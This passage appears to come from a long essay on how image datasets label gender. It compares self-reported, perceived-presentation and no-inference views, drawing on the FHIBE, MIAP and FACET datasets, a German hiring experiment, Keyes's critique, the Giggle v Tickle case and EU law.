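Self-reported answers can also be lost when they are counted. *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Crowdwork Sheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025) covers the people who annotated the pictures. Sony's targets for a diverse workforce have only two pronoun groups, "she/her/hers" and "he/him/his", and an annotator who chose neither, or both, counted as half a person in each. This is a reasonable way to fill a quota, but it assigns people who declined both labels to both groups.

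### What it costs to ask

Sony began collecting pictures in April 2023 and published the dataset in 2025. It considered ten suppliers, ran a trial with six and hired four. Collecting the images cost about $308,500, and quality checks, legal services and the data platform cost about another $450,000. These figures exclude the work of 25 researchers, engineers and managers. Collection alone cost about $30 per published photograph. At that price, collecting 400 million images with consent, as many as the web images Girrbach and colleagues labelled, would cost around $12 billion.

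Even with that money, a dataset collected this way would not resemble the web. Sony accepted only adults who could pass a short English test, and it excluded residents of mainland China, countries under US sanctions and four US states, including California and Texas. Younger people and people of African and Asian ancestry are overrepresented in its dataset. The method also necessarily excludes anyone unwilling to let a company publish their face alongside their pronouns.

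Nobody can go back and ask the people in existing web images how they identify. A few images come with a biography or a social media profile in which the person states a gender. For the rest, anyone who holds this view consistently should leave the identity column blank. That is fine for a dataset maker who doesn't need the column, but it makes it harder for a researcher to find out whether a model trained on those images treats women worse.

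Asking people their gender also creates a record that others can misuse. Porgali and colleagues illustrate the format of Meta's data with a sample entry that lists the person's gender as "transgender man", along with an age, home state, hair colour and video file name. Hutiri and Hoag acknowledge that self-identified pronouns may expose people to discrimination in some jurisdictions. Sony publishes details such as disability, pregnancy, height and weight only as totals for the whole group, but it releases pronouns with each person's pictures.

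Sony told participants about the risks in advance and compares them to the risks of posting pictures and personal details on social media. The comparison is partly fair, but most people who post pictures there don't attach a searchable table of their pronouns, ancestry and nationality. Participants' right to withdraw only partly reduces these risks. Sony promises to handle a withdrawal request within 30 days, publish a new version without the person's pictures and tell users to delete the old one, but it cannot recall publications or software that others have already derived from the data.

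Sony also lists as a safeguard that people could choose the categories that were acceptable in their circumstances. This is sensible protection, but it makes the label weaker evidence. A trans man in a country where people would harm him for being trans may give the pronouns that keep him safe, so his label records what he was willing to publish. On the ethical reading, nothing has gone wrong, because he decided what others may say about him. But a researcher who uses these labels to count the trans men in the dataset will undercount them by an unknown amount.

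A smaller difficulty is that participants could submit photographs taken as far back as 2011, and someone may have changed pronouns since then. Bettcher holds that a person's conscious gender identity can change, and under first-person authority the person would also decide how to label the younger self in the picture. Users of the dataset would need to know whether a label describes the person when the photograph was taken or when the form was filled in.

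The last limitation remains however carefully people are asked, because much unfair treatment comes from those who have never heard the pictured person's own account. An employer who rejects an application because of the photograph is reacting to how the applicant looks, which is what researchers vary in hiring experiments on appearance. If strangers take a woman for a man, they may treat her as they treat men, whatever label she would give herself.

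## The view that the label records perceived gender presentation

Many dataset makers think a gender label should record how the pictured person's gender appears to strangers, not the person's sex or gender identity.

On this view, a gender label records how the annotator read a person's appearance, because the annotator has only a photograph of that person at one moment to go on. A truthful label claims no more than the annotator had grounds for. For the person on the railway platform, it would be something like "looked masculine to three annotators". A dataset maker who shortens this to "male" leaves out the qualification that makes it true.

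The premise about truthfulness is the easiest to dispute. People often state conclusions that go beyond what they see, and a defender of the sex view can point again to the birdwatcher, who writes down a species and not a pattern of feathers. Someone who holds the appearance view can grant that guesses of sex from appearance are usually right, but argue that the dataset should still record the appearance. A researcher who wants to estimate the share of males can treat the label "looked masculine" as evidence of sex and allow for the cases where it misleads, whereas nobody can work back from the label "male" to what the annotators saw. Doctors record "looks pale" separately from "anaemic" for much the same reason.

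### Gender as something people do and others read

Long before anyone labelled images for computers, some social theorists argued that gender in daily life depends on how people act and how others interpret their actions.

The psychologists Suzanne Kessler and Wendy McKenna, in *Gender: An Ethnomethodological Approach* (1978), called the judgement that someone is a man or a woman "gender attribution". People make it about everyone they meet, almost always without seeing the genitals that supposedly settle the matter. In their study, 960 adults viewed drawings that combined features such as long or short hair, breasts or a flat chest, and a penis or a vagina. Viewers called figures with a penis male 96 percent of the time, but called figures with a vagina female only about two-thirds of the time. Kessler and McKenna concluded that people see someone as female only when they can't see the person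 as male. If annotators have the same habit, some of the surplus of men in image datasets comes from how annotators see people, not from who gets photographed.

The sociologists Candace West and Don Zimmerman argued in *Doing Gender* (1987) that people accomplish gender in their dealings with one another. They separate sex, which a society assigns by agreed biological criteria, from "sex category", which people assign to each other from appearance and behaviour. Doing gender means behaving in ways that others will judge fitting or unfitting for someone in that category. They quote a customer in a computer shop who couldn't tell whether the salesperson was a man or a woman, and who looked for clues in the person's skin, chest, shoulders, hands, voice and manner. An annotator's label is close to a judgement of sex category made without hearing the person's voice.

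The philosopher Judith Butler went further in *Gender Trouble* (1990), arguing that gender is performative. Philosophers use that word for sentences such as "I promise", which bring about the thing they name. Butler argues that dress, gesture and speech, repeated over years under social pressure, similarly produce the impression of an inner gender that they only seem to express. In *Bodies That Matter* (1993), Butler rejected the reading that people choose a gender each morning as they choose clothes.

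These theories only partly support the dataset makers. They justify treating a stranger's reading of someone's gender as a social event with its own consequences, and not just as a poor measurement of sex. But West and Zimmerman describe gender as something that happens in interaction between people, and a still photograph leaves out most of that interaction. Butler's account also fits badly with the usual caveat that a person's identity may differ from how they look, because the caveat assumes that identity exists apart from conduct. Dataset makers can do without these theories, because they need only the point that an annotator sees only how a person looks.

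### How employers respond to a face and to a name

A second argument for recording appearance is that strangers react to it, so explaining why they treat two people differently requires knowing how each person looks to them. This applies even more strongly to a model that receives only an image. If the model describes women less accurately than men, the cause must lie in how it processes something in the picture, though *Gender Artifacts* found that this may be the background rather than the person.

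In *Visibility as Vulnerability* (2026), the economist Taryn Eames reports a field experiment that separates what employers see from what they learn in other ways. Between May and September 2025, her team emailed 10,022 applications from fictitious women to German employers who had advertised on the federal employment agency's website. Each of 5,011 job postings received a matched pair. One applicant was a control whose photograph passed as that of a cisgender woman. The other carried one or two signals that she was trans, assigned at random by computer.

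German hiring customs made this possible, as Assigned Media's *Journal Club* (2026), a column on a trans news site, explains. Applicants usually attach a photograph and a reference letter from a former employer. The letters may be many years old and are hard to replace, so a trans woman's letter may still show her former male name. Eames used the letter to reveal that an applicant was trans. For the photographs, she generated faces with AI software and edited some to look slightly or much more masculine. Some of the control applicants had changed from one female name to another, so that a name change alone could not explain a difference.

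Eames counted a reply as positive if the employer offered an interview, asked for more information or asked the applicant to get in touch. The journalist Eric Dolan reported the results that October in *Hiring bias against transgender women depends on both identity and appearance* (2026).

| Signals in the application | Applications | Positive replies, compared with controls |
|---|---|---|
| former male name, face that passes as cisgender | 1,594 | about 10% fewer |
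| more masculine face, no name change | 1,689 | about 10% fewer |
| both | 1,728 | 32% fewer |

The blog post *We Have Evidence that Passability is the Gateway to Economic Freedom* (The Data Driven Trans Doc, 2026) gives the underlying rates for the first two groups. Controls received a positive reply to 47.6 percent of their applications, women with a masculinised photograph to 43.0 percent, and women with a former male name to 43.5 percent. If the two penalties had simply added up, women with both signals would have received about 17 or 18 percent fewer positive replies than controls. The actual reduction was almost twice that. One possible reason is that some employers overlook a former name, or are unsure what to make of a face, until the other signal confirms it.

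The two groups with only one signal show why appearance and identity both matter. An applicant with a masculinised face and no name change sent the same application as a cisgender woman with a masculine face would, so employers who turned her down were reacting to her looks or to what they guessed from them. Assigned Media also concludes that cisgender women with masculine features probably face this penalty too. When an applicant had a former male name and a face that passed, her appearance gave employers no cue, so those who rejected her were reacting to what they had learned from the letter.

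According to The Data Driven Trans Doc, Eames has said that a face that seems at odds with the applicant's gender appears to have a larger effect than unattractiveness alone, which suggests that the edited faces were not penalised only for being less attractive. The experiment covers only trans women, in one country, at the first stage of hiring. Assigned Media reports that the penalties almost disappeared where employers were short of applicants. It also reports that interview offers fell by 13 percent for women with a former male name and a passing face, and by 28 percent for women with a former male name and a face that did not pass.

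Work on American voters supports the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Transgender Candidates*, Baum (2026) asked people to rate invented candidates for Congress and varied independently whether the candidate was trans and how the candidate looked. Trans candidates received worse ratings than otherwise identical cisgender ones, and visible gender presentation affected the ratings separately. Which characteristic matters can also depend on the setting. A London School of Economics blog post describes an earlier hiring experiment in Sweden. In occupations where most workers are women, women tended to get more positive replies than men, whether or not the applicants were trans. In occupations dominated by men, trans applicants of either gender got fewer positive replies than cisgender applicants.

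The German results are good evidence that a dataset needs a column for appearance, and equally good evidence that it needs more than that one column. A label for how people look would miss the women whom employers rejected over an old name. It might also miss many of the others, because an annotator with only two genders to choose from could still label a slightly masculinised woman "feminine", which would put her in the same group as the controls. A man with the same face would presumably not have lost replies over it, so the face seems to have mattered because employers saw it next to a woman's name, which annotators don't see.

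### How Google's annotators labelled presentation

*A Step Toward More Inclusive People Annotations for Fairness* sets out a full procedure for recording perceived gender presentation. In 2021, the Google researchers behind it relabelled 100,000 of the roughly 9 million images in Open Images to create More Inclusive Annotations for People (MIAP).

They first fixed a problem that gender labels had caused. For the original collection, a program proposed labels such as "person", "woman" or "suit" for each picture, and people confirmed or rejected them. Annotators then drew boxes around the things named, but in most of the collection they used only the most specific labels. If a picture had the labels "person" and "woman" but not "man", they boxed the woman and left out any men beside her. In one wedding picture they boxed the bride but not the groom, and in a military picture they left out a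 woman in uniform. A program that learns to find people from such boxes may learn to miss people like those left out.

For MIAP, annotators boxed every person before anyone considered gender. This added people to 30 percent of the pictures and raised the number of boxes from 357,870 to 454,331. Feminine labels rose by 32 percent and masculine labels by 21 percent, so the old procedure had missed, or boxed only as "person", a larger share of the people who look feminine than of those who look masculine.

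Annotators then described each person's gender presentation as "predominantly feminine", "predominantly masculine" or "unknown", and separately chose a rough age range. According to the written guidelines, norms of gender expression differ between cultures and have changed over time, and no single feature determines a person's gender presentation. A person can wear jewellery and still present as predominantly masculine, or have short hair and present as predominantly feminine. Example pictures, including some of women with short hair, illustrated this.

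Annotators were to choose "unknown" when the picture held too little information, but they didn't need to see a face. An annotator following the instructions correctly could therefore label the person on the platform "predominantly masculine" from the suit and haircut alone. The label would also be true in MIAP's sense, whoever the person turned out to be.

The advice against stereotypes is hard to reconcile with the argument from how people are treated. If the label is meant to record what ordinary observers see, it should capture their stereotypes too. Employers who reject applicants haven't read the annotators' guidelines, so training annotators to avoid stereotypes makes the label a worse guide to the treatment people receive. The researchers also call the short-haired people in the example pictures "women", which suggests that annotators should decide whether someone is a woman and then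 choose "feminine" to match. A woman who intends to look masculine, and succeeds, might then be wrongly labelled feminine. In MIAP's defence, an untrained annotator who labels everyone with short hair masculine would also be a poor stand-in for employers, most of whom know that some women have short hair.

The researchers left out "non-binary" because it names a gender identity, which nobody can label from an image. They recommend recording identity only where people can report it themselves. This is consistent with the rest of the scheme, since "predominantly feminine" describes how someone looks, and a non-binary person may look feminine, masculine or neither. However, "unknown" is the only option left for someone who is clearly visible but fits neither description, so the label groups them with people the annotators couldn't see properly.

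MIAP's annotators described 100,672 people (22.2 percent) as predominantly feminine, 174,047 (38.3 percent) as predominantly masculine and 179,612 (39.5 percent) as unknown. Among people labeled feminine or masculine, there were about 1.7 masculine people for each feminine one, compared with 1.9 under the old labels. The large share of unknowns is probably the best sign that the procedure worked as intended. Earlier captioners had guessed the gender of distant skiers and people under blankets, but MIAP's annotators often declined to guess.

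Those counts predate a final change. Before releasing the dataset, the researchers set gender to "unknown" for all 28,806 people marked as young, as a precaution. Some of them were probably "unknown" already, so the share of unknowns in the released file is between 39.5 and 45.9 percent. Users of that file can't tell whether a child was labeled "unknown" because of what the picture showed or because of the precaution.

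The researchers also say that nobody should use the data to build gender or age classifiers, because outside fairness research the risks of such programs outweigh any benefits. They want the labels used for disaggregated evaluation, such as checking whether a program finds feminine-looking people in a crowd as reliably as masculine-looking ones. Someone who has downloaded the file can ignore this request, but the change to the children's labels is firmer because it removes the information. To avoid copying a classifier's biases, the researchers had people choose the labels, though the program that proposed the original labels still influenced which pictures were eligible for the sample.

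### How other datasets apply the idea

*FACET* (2023) is a set of photographs for testing whether vision models work equally well for different people. It covers 52 categories of person, mostly occupations and activities, such as nurse or guitarist. Its annotators came from the United States, Colombia, Egypt, Kenya, the Philippines and Taiwan, which matters if a label is true only relative to some group of observers. For skin tone, *FACET* combined the answers of three annotators, because a viewer's skin tone can affect how dark another person's skin appears. It did not combine answers for gender presentation, although a viewer's upbringing could plausibly affect that judgement just as much.

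The VISOGENDER dataset of Hall and colleagues is much smaller, and the researchers chose and labelled the pictures themselves instead of using outside observers.

| | MIAP | *FACET* | VISOGENDER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | predominantly feminine, predominantly masculine, unknown | more stereotypically female, more stereotypically male, non-binary, unknown | feminine, masculine |
| Who chose them | annotators with written guidelines | trained annotators in six countries | the researchers |
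| Size | 454,331 people in 100,000 pictures | about 50,000 people in 32,000 pictures | 690 pictures |
| Feminine and masculine | 22.2% and 38.3% | 21% and 67% | equal by design |
| Unknown | 39.5% | 11% | no such label |

The difference in unknowns is probably due more to the pictures than to the annotators. MIAP's annotators drew boxes around everyone, however small or hidden, while *FACET* included only people who matched one of its categories and excluded pictures with more than five such people.

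*FACET* has a "non-binary" label, which its annotators gave to 95 people, about one in 500. Elsewhere the paper calls the same group "outside of gender binary", which better describes something an annotator could see. The group is so small that results for it are unreliable. One model traced these people's outlines noticeably less accurately than anyone else's, but a few difficult pictures could have caused that.

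The labels are more useful for the two large groups. *FACET* used them to test CLIP, a widely used model that matches pictures with text. It compared how often CLIP recognised, for example, nurses as nurses among people who look more stereotypically female and among people who look more stereotypically male. CLIP recognised feminine-looking nurses 12.9 percentage points more often than masculine-looking ones, and masculine-looking gardeners 16.4 points more often than feminine-looking ones. The labels don't need to match anyone's identity for this purpose, because the model had no access to identity either.

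Hall and colleagues had a harder time keeping appearance and identity apart. They say they can't know which pronouns the people in their pictures use. Yet their test gives a model a picture of a feminine-looking doctor and marks "her stethoscope" as the correct caption. "Her" refers to the doctor, so if the doctor uses "he", the caption is wrong no matter how many observers would have written it. Hall and colleagues also acknowledge that a model must predict gender well to score well on the test, and that others could misuse that ability for surveillance. A benchmark could avoid the first problem by asking which caption most observers would choose, but the surveillance problem would remain.

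More recent datasets have adopted the word "perceived" without the rest of the procedure. *Vision-Language Models display a strong gender bias* (2025) uses 220 face photographs, half "perceived male" and half "perceived female". For *SynPAIN* (2025), a set of computer-generated faces with and without expressions of pain, two annotators judged the "perceived gender" of each face, and their judgments always matched each other and the intended gender. "Perceived gender" is an especially good name for a label on such faces, because a generated face belongs to nobody and so has no sex or gender identity that could be mislabelled. The perfect agreement suggests that the faces are clear-cut examples, so it is weak evidence that annotators would agree as readily about photographs of real people.

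Some projects drop the distinction in their instructions. *PixelSmile* (2026), a project on editing facial expressions, has a model describe each picture and tells it to report "only visible facts", including "gender" as male, female, androgynous or unknown. Girrbach and colleagues call their labels for web images "perceived binary gender", but they asked their three models "What is the gender of the person in the image?" The models could decline to answer, as MIAP's annotators could, but the question was about the person's gender rather than their appearance. Such cases give some support to the complaint that renaming the label changes nothing.

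## The view that gender should not be inferred from images

Some critics would object to gender labels on photographs even if the labels were always correct and named as carefully as possible. They believe a picture doesn't entitle anyone to say what gender a person is, so programs shouldn't try to infer it and dataset makers shouldn't supply the training examples. These critics write mostly about automatic gender recognition, because its guesses can have immediate consequences for the person on camera.

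### Keyes's contradiction

Keyes, who surveyed the research papers on gender classifiers, considers two defences of the technology. The first is that mistakes about trans people are ordinary errors, since every algorithm makes some and trans people are few. Keyes answers that errors falling mainly on one group are a form of discrimination, and that trans people already face similar errors in medical systems, legal systems and bathrooms. The second defence is that developers could add trans people to the training images. Keyes grants that some have done this and technically succeeded, but their systems still had to put everyone in a category, and it is hard to see how any list of categories could cover every non-binary gender.

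The central argument would apply even to a system that made no mistakes. A gender recognition system treats gender as something that others assign, whether it relies on bone structure, clothes or hair length. Trans people's gender differs from the one society assumed, which shows that self-knowledge matters more than outside assignment in defining gender. A system that properly included trans people would have to respect this, so it could not assign genders to people without their consent. Keyes therefore calls a trans-inclusive system for "non-consensually defining someone's gender" a "contradiction in terms".

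Opponents can reject the premise about self-knowledge. Anyone who agrees with Byrne that a woman is an adult human female will say that a trans woman's sincere belief that she is a woman is not knowledge. The existence of trans people doesn't establish the premise by itself, because someone could accept that people sometimes know their gender better than whoever recorded their sex at birth without accepting that their word always settles the matter. Bettcher and Woollard argue for the premise, so how far a reader accepts Keyes's conclusion depends partly on how convincing they find those arguments.

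Even someone who accepts everything Bettcher says can doubt that recognition systems assign gender, because guessing a person's gender differs from defining it. Someone who gets an email from "Andrea" might guess that the sender is a woman, then drop the guess on meeting an Italian man of that name. A developer could similarly build a classifier to predict what gender people would give if asked, and count a prediction as wrong whenever the person disagreed.

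Keyes describes a similar test, in which researchers ran commercial software on Twitter users' profile pictures and compared the results with the users' descriptions of themselves. Of the 2,433 people who used words such as "wife" or "mom", the software classified 82 percent as female. Of the 2,033 who used words such as "husband" or "dude", it classified 86 percent as male. The researchers still assumed that there were two genders, but there is no contradiction in treating the software's output as a guess and checking it against people's own words.

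Keyes could reply that a guess remains a guess only while somebody is prepared to revise it. When the output is used to control a door or fill in a spreadsheet, nobody consults the person, and for that purpose the output is the person's gender. This is a good reply, but it attributes the contradiction to how people use the system. A system that always deferred to what the person said would not have this problem. Keyes nevertheless advises designers and researchers to avoid the technology altogether, arguing that nothing could make "external inference of gender compatible with trans lives". The argument about contradiction doesn't quite support that advice.

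It also applies only to systems that people haven't agreed to. Someone who sends a selfie to an app that promises to check it has consented to some extent, although a person who must either be scanned or stay out has little choice.

Taken literally, Keyes's argument doesn't cover a label meant to record only appearance, such as MIAP's "predominantly masculine". That label doesn't define the gender of the person pictured, so it can't override what the person would say. Keyes does mention clothing and hair length, but as cues for deciding whether someone is a man or a woman, which MIAP's annotators were not supposed to decide. But in practice, a shop that shows suits to people who "look masculine" treats them exactly as it would if the label were "man", and the different wording does little to help a trans woman sorted this way. Someone persuaded by Keyes can therefore accept a researcher counting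 how people look, while objecting to anyone who acts on the label towards a particular person.

Keyes asks designers to consider whether a product has to be gendered at all, and whether gender is the variable they need. A car advertiser, for example, can look for people interested in cars instead of relying on gender. Researchers who do need gender should ask for it or rely on what people disclose. For Twitter, Keyes suggests looking in users' profile data for pronouns, informal terms such as "enby" (non-binary) and hashtags common among trans users. This still infers gender without asking people, though it respects their self-definition by using words they chose. It protects their privacy less well, because it would identify individual trans users, which a classifier with two categories can't do.

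### What trans people told interviewers

Keyes writes as a trans researcher but warns readers not to take the paper as "the trans view". Hamidi and colleagues had interviewed 13 trans people, most of whom described themselves as non-binary, genderqueer or something similar. The researchers included three people who worked in technology, in case technical expertise led to different attitudes. They found participants through Facebook groups, personal contacts and fliers in community centres, and spoke to each by phone, usually for more than an hour.

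The interviewers described possible uses of gender recognition in marketing, security and robots, choosing examples that were not obviously good or bad. They also asked participants to imagine software getting their gender right and getting it wrong. All 13 had serious concerns about the assumptions behind such systems, and none could think of a benefit to users. The three participants who were technologists disliked the idea as much as the others.

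Participants disagreed about whether a machine's mistake would hurt more than a person's. Seven thought it would be worse. Some said that a person, unlike a machine, will listen to a correction. Others said that computers seem objective, so the judgment would feel more final, and one pointed out that a whole team of developers would be behind it. Three thought it would be about the same, since people design the machine. The remaining three thought it would be better, because a machine has no intentions or because they would blame the design.

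The study is good evidence of why trans people object, but much weaker evidence of how common each reason is. It had few participants, who chose to take part and judged imagined scenarios rather than reporting how software had treated them. The disagreement is still informative, because if a machine's mistake hurts more when people believe the machine is objective, a company that advertises its software's accuracy may make each remaining error more hurtful.

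Some participants' fears did not depend on the software making errors. One technologist worried that opponents of trans rights could use it to out and track any trans person. Another participant feared that a government could use it to exclude trans people from public jobs. Software that identified sex perfectly from faces would serve those purposes best, so developers cannot answer these fears by promising better accuracy, at least where accuracy means agreement with sex assigned at birth.

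Participants suggested simpler designs. One said a robot should introduce itself, ask the person's name and offer coffee, which it can do without pronouns. Hamidi and colleagues recommend that systems tell people whether and how they will assign them a gender, let them decline, and let them define and later edit their own gender. However, they stop short of Keyes's conclusion, writing that they are "not necessarily arguing for the elimination" of gender recognition.

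### An older habit of measuring bodies

Scheuerman, Pape and Hanna (2021), in *Auto-essentialization*, object to automated tools that infer gender from images because of the practice's colonial history. By "auto-essentialization" they mean using automated tools to revive the colonial idea that race and sex are fixed essences that experts can read from the body. They argue that colonial governments imposed two sexes on societies that had other arrangements. In India, British officials sought the gradual "extinction" of hijras, partly through the Criminal Tribes Act.

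Scientists also used differences between the sexes to rank races. The sexologist Havelock Ellis claimed that white women's broad hips were a mark of the highest races. He also claimed that Jewish men had wide hips and Jewish women narrow ones, and took this as a sign of inferiority. The criminologist Cesare Lombroso measured the faces and skulls of Italian prisoners and colonised peoples to argue that some people inherit criminality. Belgian scientists in Rwanda measured faces to separate Tutsi from Hutu. In 1933 the colonial authorities introduced identity cards that stated the holder's ethnicity, and killers relied on these cards in the 1994 genocide.

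Scheuerman and colleagues see the same project in early programs for telling male from female faces. One program from 1992 used 16 facial features but gave noticeable weight only to eyebrow thickness, the distance between eyebrows and eyes, and nose width. It correctly classified 92 percent of the pictures used to build it but only 87.5 percent of new ones. Most of the people in the pictures were white undergraduates. Scheuerman and colleagues conclude that such features do not map onto a male/female binary.

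That conclusion doesn't follow, since 16 simple measurements would produce mistakes even if sex divided people perfectly. A method's ugly origin also doesn't show that it is inaccurate or harmful today. The history doesn't fully fit the argument either, because scientists looking for the essence of sex mostly measured parts of the body other than the face, as Scheuerman and colleagues acknowledge.

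The history is more useful as a warning about whom the programs will misclassify. If scientists treated white bodies as the model of sex difference, and developers then trained programs mostly on white faces, one would expect the programs to misclassify Black women. Scheuerman and colleagues describe *AI, Ain't I A Woman?*, a spoken-word piece by the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini, in which Amazon's software labels the journalist Ida B. Wells "appears to be male" with 92.9 percent confidence.

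Developers can reduce errors of this kind, and three companies did so after Buolamwini and a colleague published tests of their products. Scheuerman and colleagues reply that a more accurate program still relies on the idea that the essence of womanhood can be found in the structure of the face. A developer could answer that a program can predict how observers would describe a face without relying on that idea. This would be a fair answer from a company that had said its program did this, but Quaresmini and Zanotti note that companies typically don't document whether their tools classify gender identity or sex. Scheuerman and colleagues also leave open whether tightly limited uses, such as making systems fairer to marginalised groups, could be separated from this history.

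### From a wrong label to harm

Much of the writing on harm concerns what would happen if people deployed gender recognition widely. Fewer cases have actually occurred.

| Use | What has happened | What critics foresee |
|---|---|---|
| Access to a space | a women-only app screened selfies with software | cameras at bathroom doors that alert a guard |
| Advertising | a billboard crashed and exposed software that guessed viewers' age and gender | screens that misgender people as they walk past |
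| Description of pictures | commercial software labelled pictures of famous Black women as male | wrong words that blind users hear and repeat |
| Research | social media studies used two-gender software without noting its limits | research from which trans communities are missing |

Keyes gives the fullest account of what could happen if software at a bathroom door misclassified a trans woman and alerted a guard. The guard might ask for identification, which may not show her gender because many places make it difficult to change the gender marker. He might send her to the men's room, where she could be in danger, make her leave the building, or call the police.

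The prediction is credible because people already call the police on trans people in bathrooms. The camera would send alerts automatically and check everyone who walked in. Keyes adds that an architect who relied on such doors would have little reason to include all-gender bathrooms, since the system works only where bathrooms are gendered. A non-binary person might then be shut out of every bathroom in the building.

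One research paper proposed billboards that would show cars to men and dresses to women. A trans man who sees the picture switch to dresses as he approaches can infer that the software has classified him as a woman, and so can anyone walking with him. Each mistake does relatively little harm, so the argument that these mistakes matter depends on repetition. Quaresmini and Zanotti cite a survey in which 59 percent of non-binary participants, and 25 percent of trans men and women, said that others misgendered them daily. One of Hamidi and colleagues' interviewees called misgendering "death by a thousand paper cuts". Research that Keyes cites links misgendering to lower self-esteem and a stronger sense of stigma, but it concerns mistakes by people. The evidence that a billboard's mistakes would have similar effects still consists largely of interviewees' expectations.

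When image-description software gets someone's gender wrong, that person may never find out, because sighted users seldom see the descriptions. For example, software might wrongly describe a posted photograph of three friends as "a man and two women at a table", and a blind friend's screen reader would read this aloud. The blind friend cannot check the description against the picture and may repeat the mistake in conversation.

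A classifier with only two outputs harms non-binary people in a different way. It either puts them in one of its two categories or gives an unclear result, which tempts researchers to discard the picture. Either way, the finished study records no one as non-binary. Keyes suspects that the software also narrows the thinking of the researchers who use it. It is just as possible that researchers who already thought in two categories saw nothing wrong with the software.

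One documented harm came from the making of a dataset. The computer scientist Karl Ricanek collected, largely without consent, YouTube videos that trans people had made to document their transitions on hormones. He used them to study how well face recognition handles such changes. According to Scheuerman and colleagues, he later apologised but defended the research question, which he said was whether a terrorist could take hormones to get past face recognition at a border. The research therefore treated transition as a possible disguise. The dataset is no longer available.

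### A selfie at the door of a women-only app

Giggle was an Australian social network for women. New users sent a selfie, and software from the company Kairos checked whether the face was female. Roxanne Tickle, a trans woman, joined in 2021 after the software accepted her selfie. Some months later a person reviewed her picture, judged that she was a man and blocked her account. Quaresmini and Zanotti note that many sources identify the reviewer as Sall Grover, Giggle's founder. Tickle sued Grover and Giggle.

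Grover has said that her experience of sexual violence led her to create a space that men could not enter by deception. She says she agrees with science on biological sex, and the company described its screening as "Bio-Science, not pseudo-science like phrenology". In court, she and Giggle argued that sex is fixed, that Tickle is male, and that Australian law allows a women-only service as a step towards equality. Tickle argued that she is a woman, that her amended birth certificate records her as female, and that Giggle excluded her because of her gender identity.

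In August 2024 Justice Robert Bromwich of the Federal Court ruled for Tickle and awarded her 10,000 Australian dollars. He did not accept that sex, in its ordinary modern meaning, is unchangeable. He found insufficient evidence that Giggle had removed Tickle directly because of her gender identity. He did find indirect discrimination, because Giggle had in effect required users to look like cisgender women in their photographs, which put trans women at a disadvantage. The ruling that Giggle had discriminated stood, and in September 2026 the High Court refused to let Grover challenge it, as Maskell reported in *Female-only app Giggle For Girls loses appeal in trans discrimination case* (2026).

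The case is an awkward example for critics of gender recognition because the software admitted Tickle and a human reviewer removed her. Quaresmini and Zanotti say that the software classified her correctly. On Grover's view, it made a mistake that the reviewer corrected. Grover disagrees with Quaresmini and Zanotti about the same output because they mean different things by "woman". By Keyes's argument, both decisions would be wrong, since neither the software nor the reviewer should have decided from a face whether Tickle was a woman.

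A rule that users must look like cisgender women can also exclude a cisgender woman with a heavy jaw or cropped hair. Grover could reply that keeping men out is worth some errors, and that a woman whom the software wrongly rejects can ask for a review. But then someone else would look at her picture and decide whether she looked female enough.

### What companies and lawmakers have done

In February 2020 Google told developers that its Cloud Vision service would label people "person" instead of "man" or "woman", saying that gender cannot be inferred from appearance. In June 2022 Microsoft announced that its Face service would stop inferring gender, along with age, emotion, hair and make-up. New customers immediately lost the option to use these features, and existing customers had a year to stop using them. Microsoft said it would still build such features into accessibility products like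 Seeing AI, its app that describes the world to blind people.

Amazon has kept its gender label but limited what it claims the label shows. Its Rekognition service returns "male" or "female" with a confidence score. Amazon's documentation says the prediction is based on the appearance of the face in the image and does not indicate gender identity. It gives the example of a male actor whom the software might label female because he is wearing a long-haired wig and earrings for a role. Amazon advises against using the prediction for decisions that affect someone's rights, privacy or access to services, but customers can ignore this advice because the software returns the same label however they use it.

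The withdrawals ended particular products, but tools that can infer gender from pictures are now more widely available than before. General vision-language models will do it on request, as they did for Girrbach and colleagues. Google published MIAP, which labels gender presentation, the year after it dropped "man" and "woman" from its commercial service. The two decisions are consistent if recording appearance for a fairness test differs from telling a paying customer that someone is a man.

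In the European Union, campaigners asked for a ban on automatic recognition of both gender and sexual orientation. Since February 2025, the AI Act has prohibited systems that use people's biometric data to infer their race, political opinions, trade union membership, religious or philosophical beliefs, sex life or sexual orientation, but this ban does not include gender.

A gender classifier may instead fall into the Act's "high-risk" class, which includes biometric categorisation by "sensitive or protected attributes". Whether gender is such an attribute is arguable. EU equality law protects people from sex discrimination, but the Act's preamble refers to the special categories in data protection law, which include neither sex nor gender. If the classifier is high-risk, its provider will have to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Amendments in 2026 postponed the start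 of these duties from August that year to December 2027. A simpler duty, in force since August 2026, requires organisations that use biometric categorisation to tell the people exposed to it, with some exceptions. A billboard operator that secretly categorised passers-by would probably be in breach.

### Describing pictures to people who cannot see them

The best reason to allow some inference is that it helps blind users. Sighted people quickly form an impression of the gender of everyone in a photograph, and nobody asks them not to. Describing a photograph only as "three people at a table" denies blind readers that impression in order to protect the people pictured from a mistake that sighted viewers also make.

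Some people are both blind and trans, so the conflict between the two groups' interests is less clear-cut than this suggests. For *It's Complicated* (2021), Cynthia Bennett and colleagues interviewed screen reader users who were also people of colour, non-binary or trans, and asked how image descriptions should treat appearance. Such a person may want to know how the people in a friend's photograph look, but not want anyone to guess about their own appearance.

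A common compromise is to describe hair, clothes and build instead of stating gender, which often leaves the reader to guess it. This has the advantage that "a person with a beard and a floral dress" tells a blind reader what a sighted viewer sees and lets the reader draw the conclusion. But such descriptions are longer, and they become tedious over a hundred pictures. Often the simplest solution is for the person who posts a picture to write the description, since they may know the friends in it and how those friends describe themselves. Software doesn't know this, and if the picture shows strangers, the person posting it may not either.

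Scheuerman and Brubaker (2021), in *Gender Recognition Technology*, sharply criticise existing gender recognition but conclude that removing identity from a system may not always be the most equitable solution. They point out that algorithms for predicting reoffending have shown racial bias even when their training data did not include race.

### Letting people correct the label

Quaresmini and Zanotti look for a position between Keyes's rejection of gender recognition and the way companies now use it. They don't defend the technology, but they doubt that a complete ban is feasible while companies profit from it. They take ordinary conversation as their model, where someone who uses the wrong pronoun can apologise and use the right one from then on.

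Their system photographs the user's face and shows a predicted gender. The user then has five seconds to accept it or type "man", "woman" or "non-binary", and whatever the user types is final. Users can choose to contribute their photographs and corrections as training data. These contributions matter because the system learns from a dataset with only two labels, so at first it never predicts "non-binary". The designers had built a preliminary prototype but not released it.

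People might lie when they correct their labels. If a car park reserved spaces near the exit for women, a man could change his label to take one. Quaresmini and Zanotti answer that nobody should use gender recognition to grant or refuse a service, so he would gain nothing by lying. This rule would do more for trans people than the correction button, because it would forbid both bathroom cameras and Giggle's selfie check. It would do so whether or not women-only spaces are legitimate.

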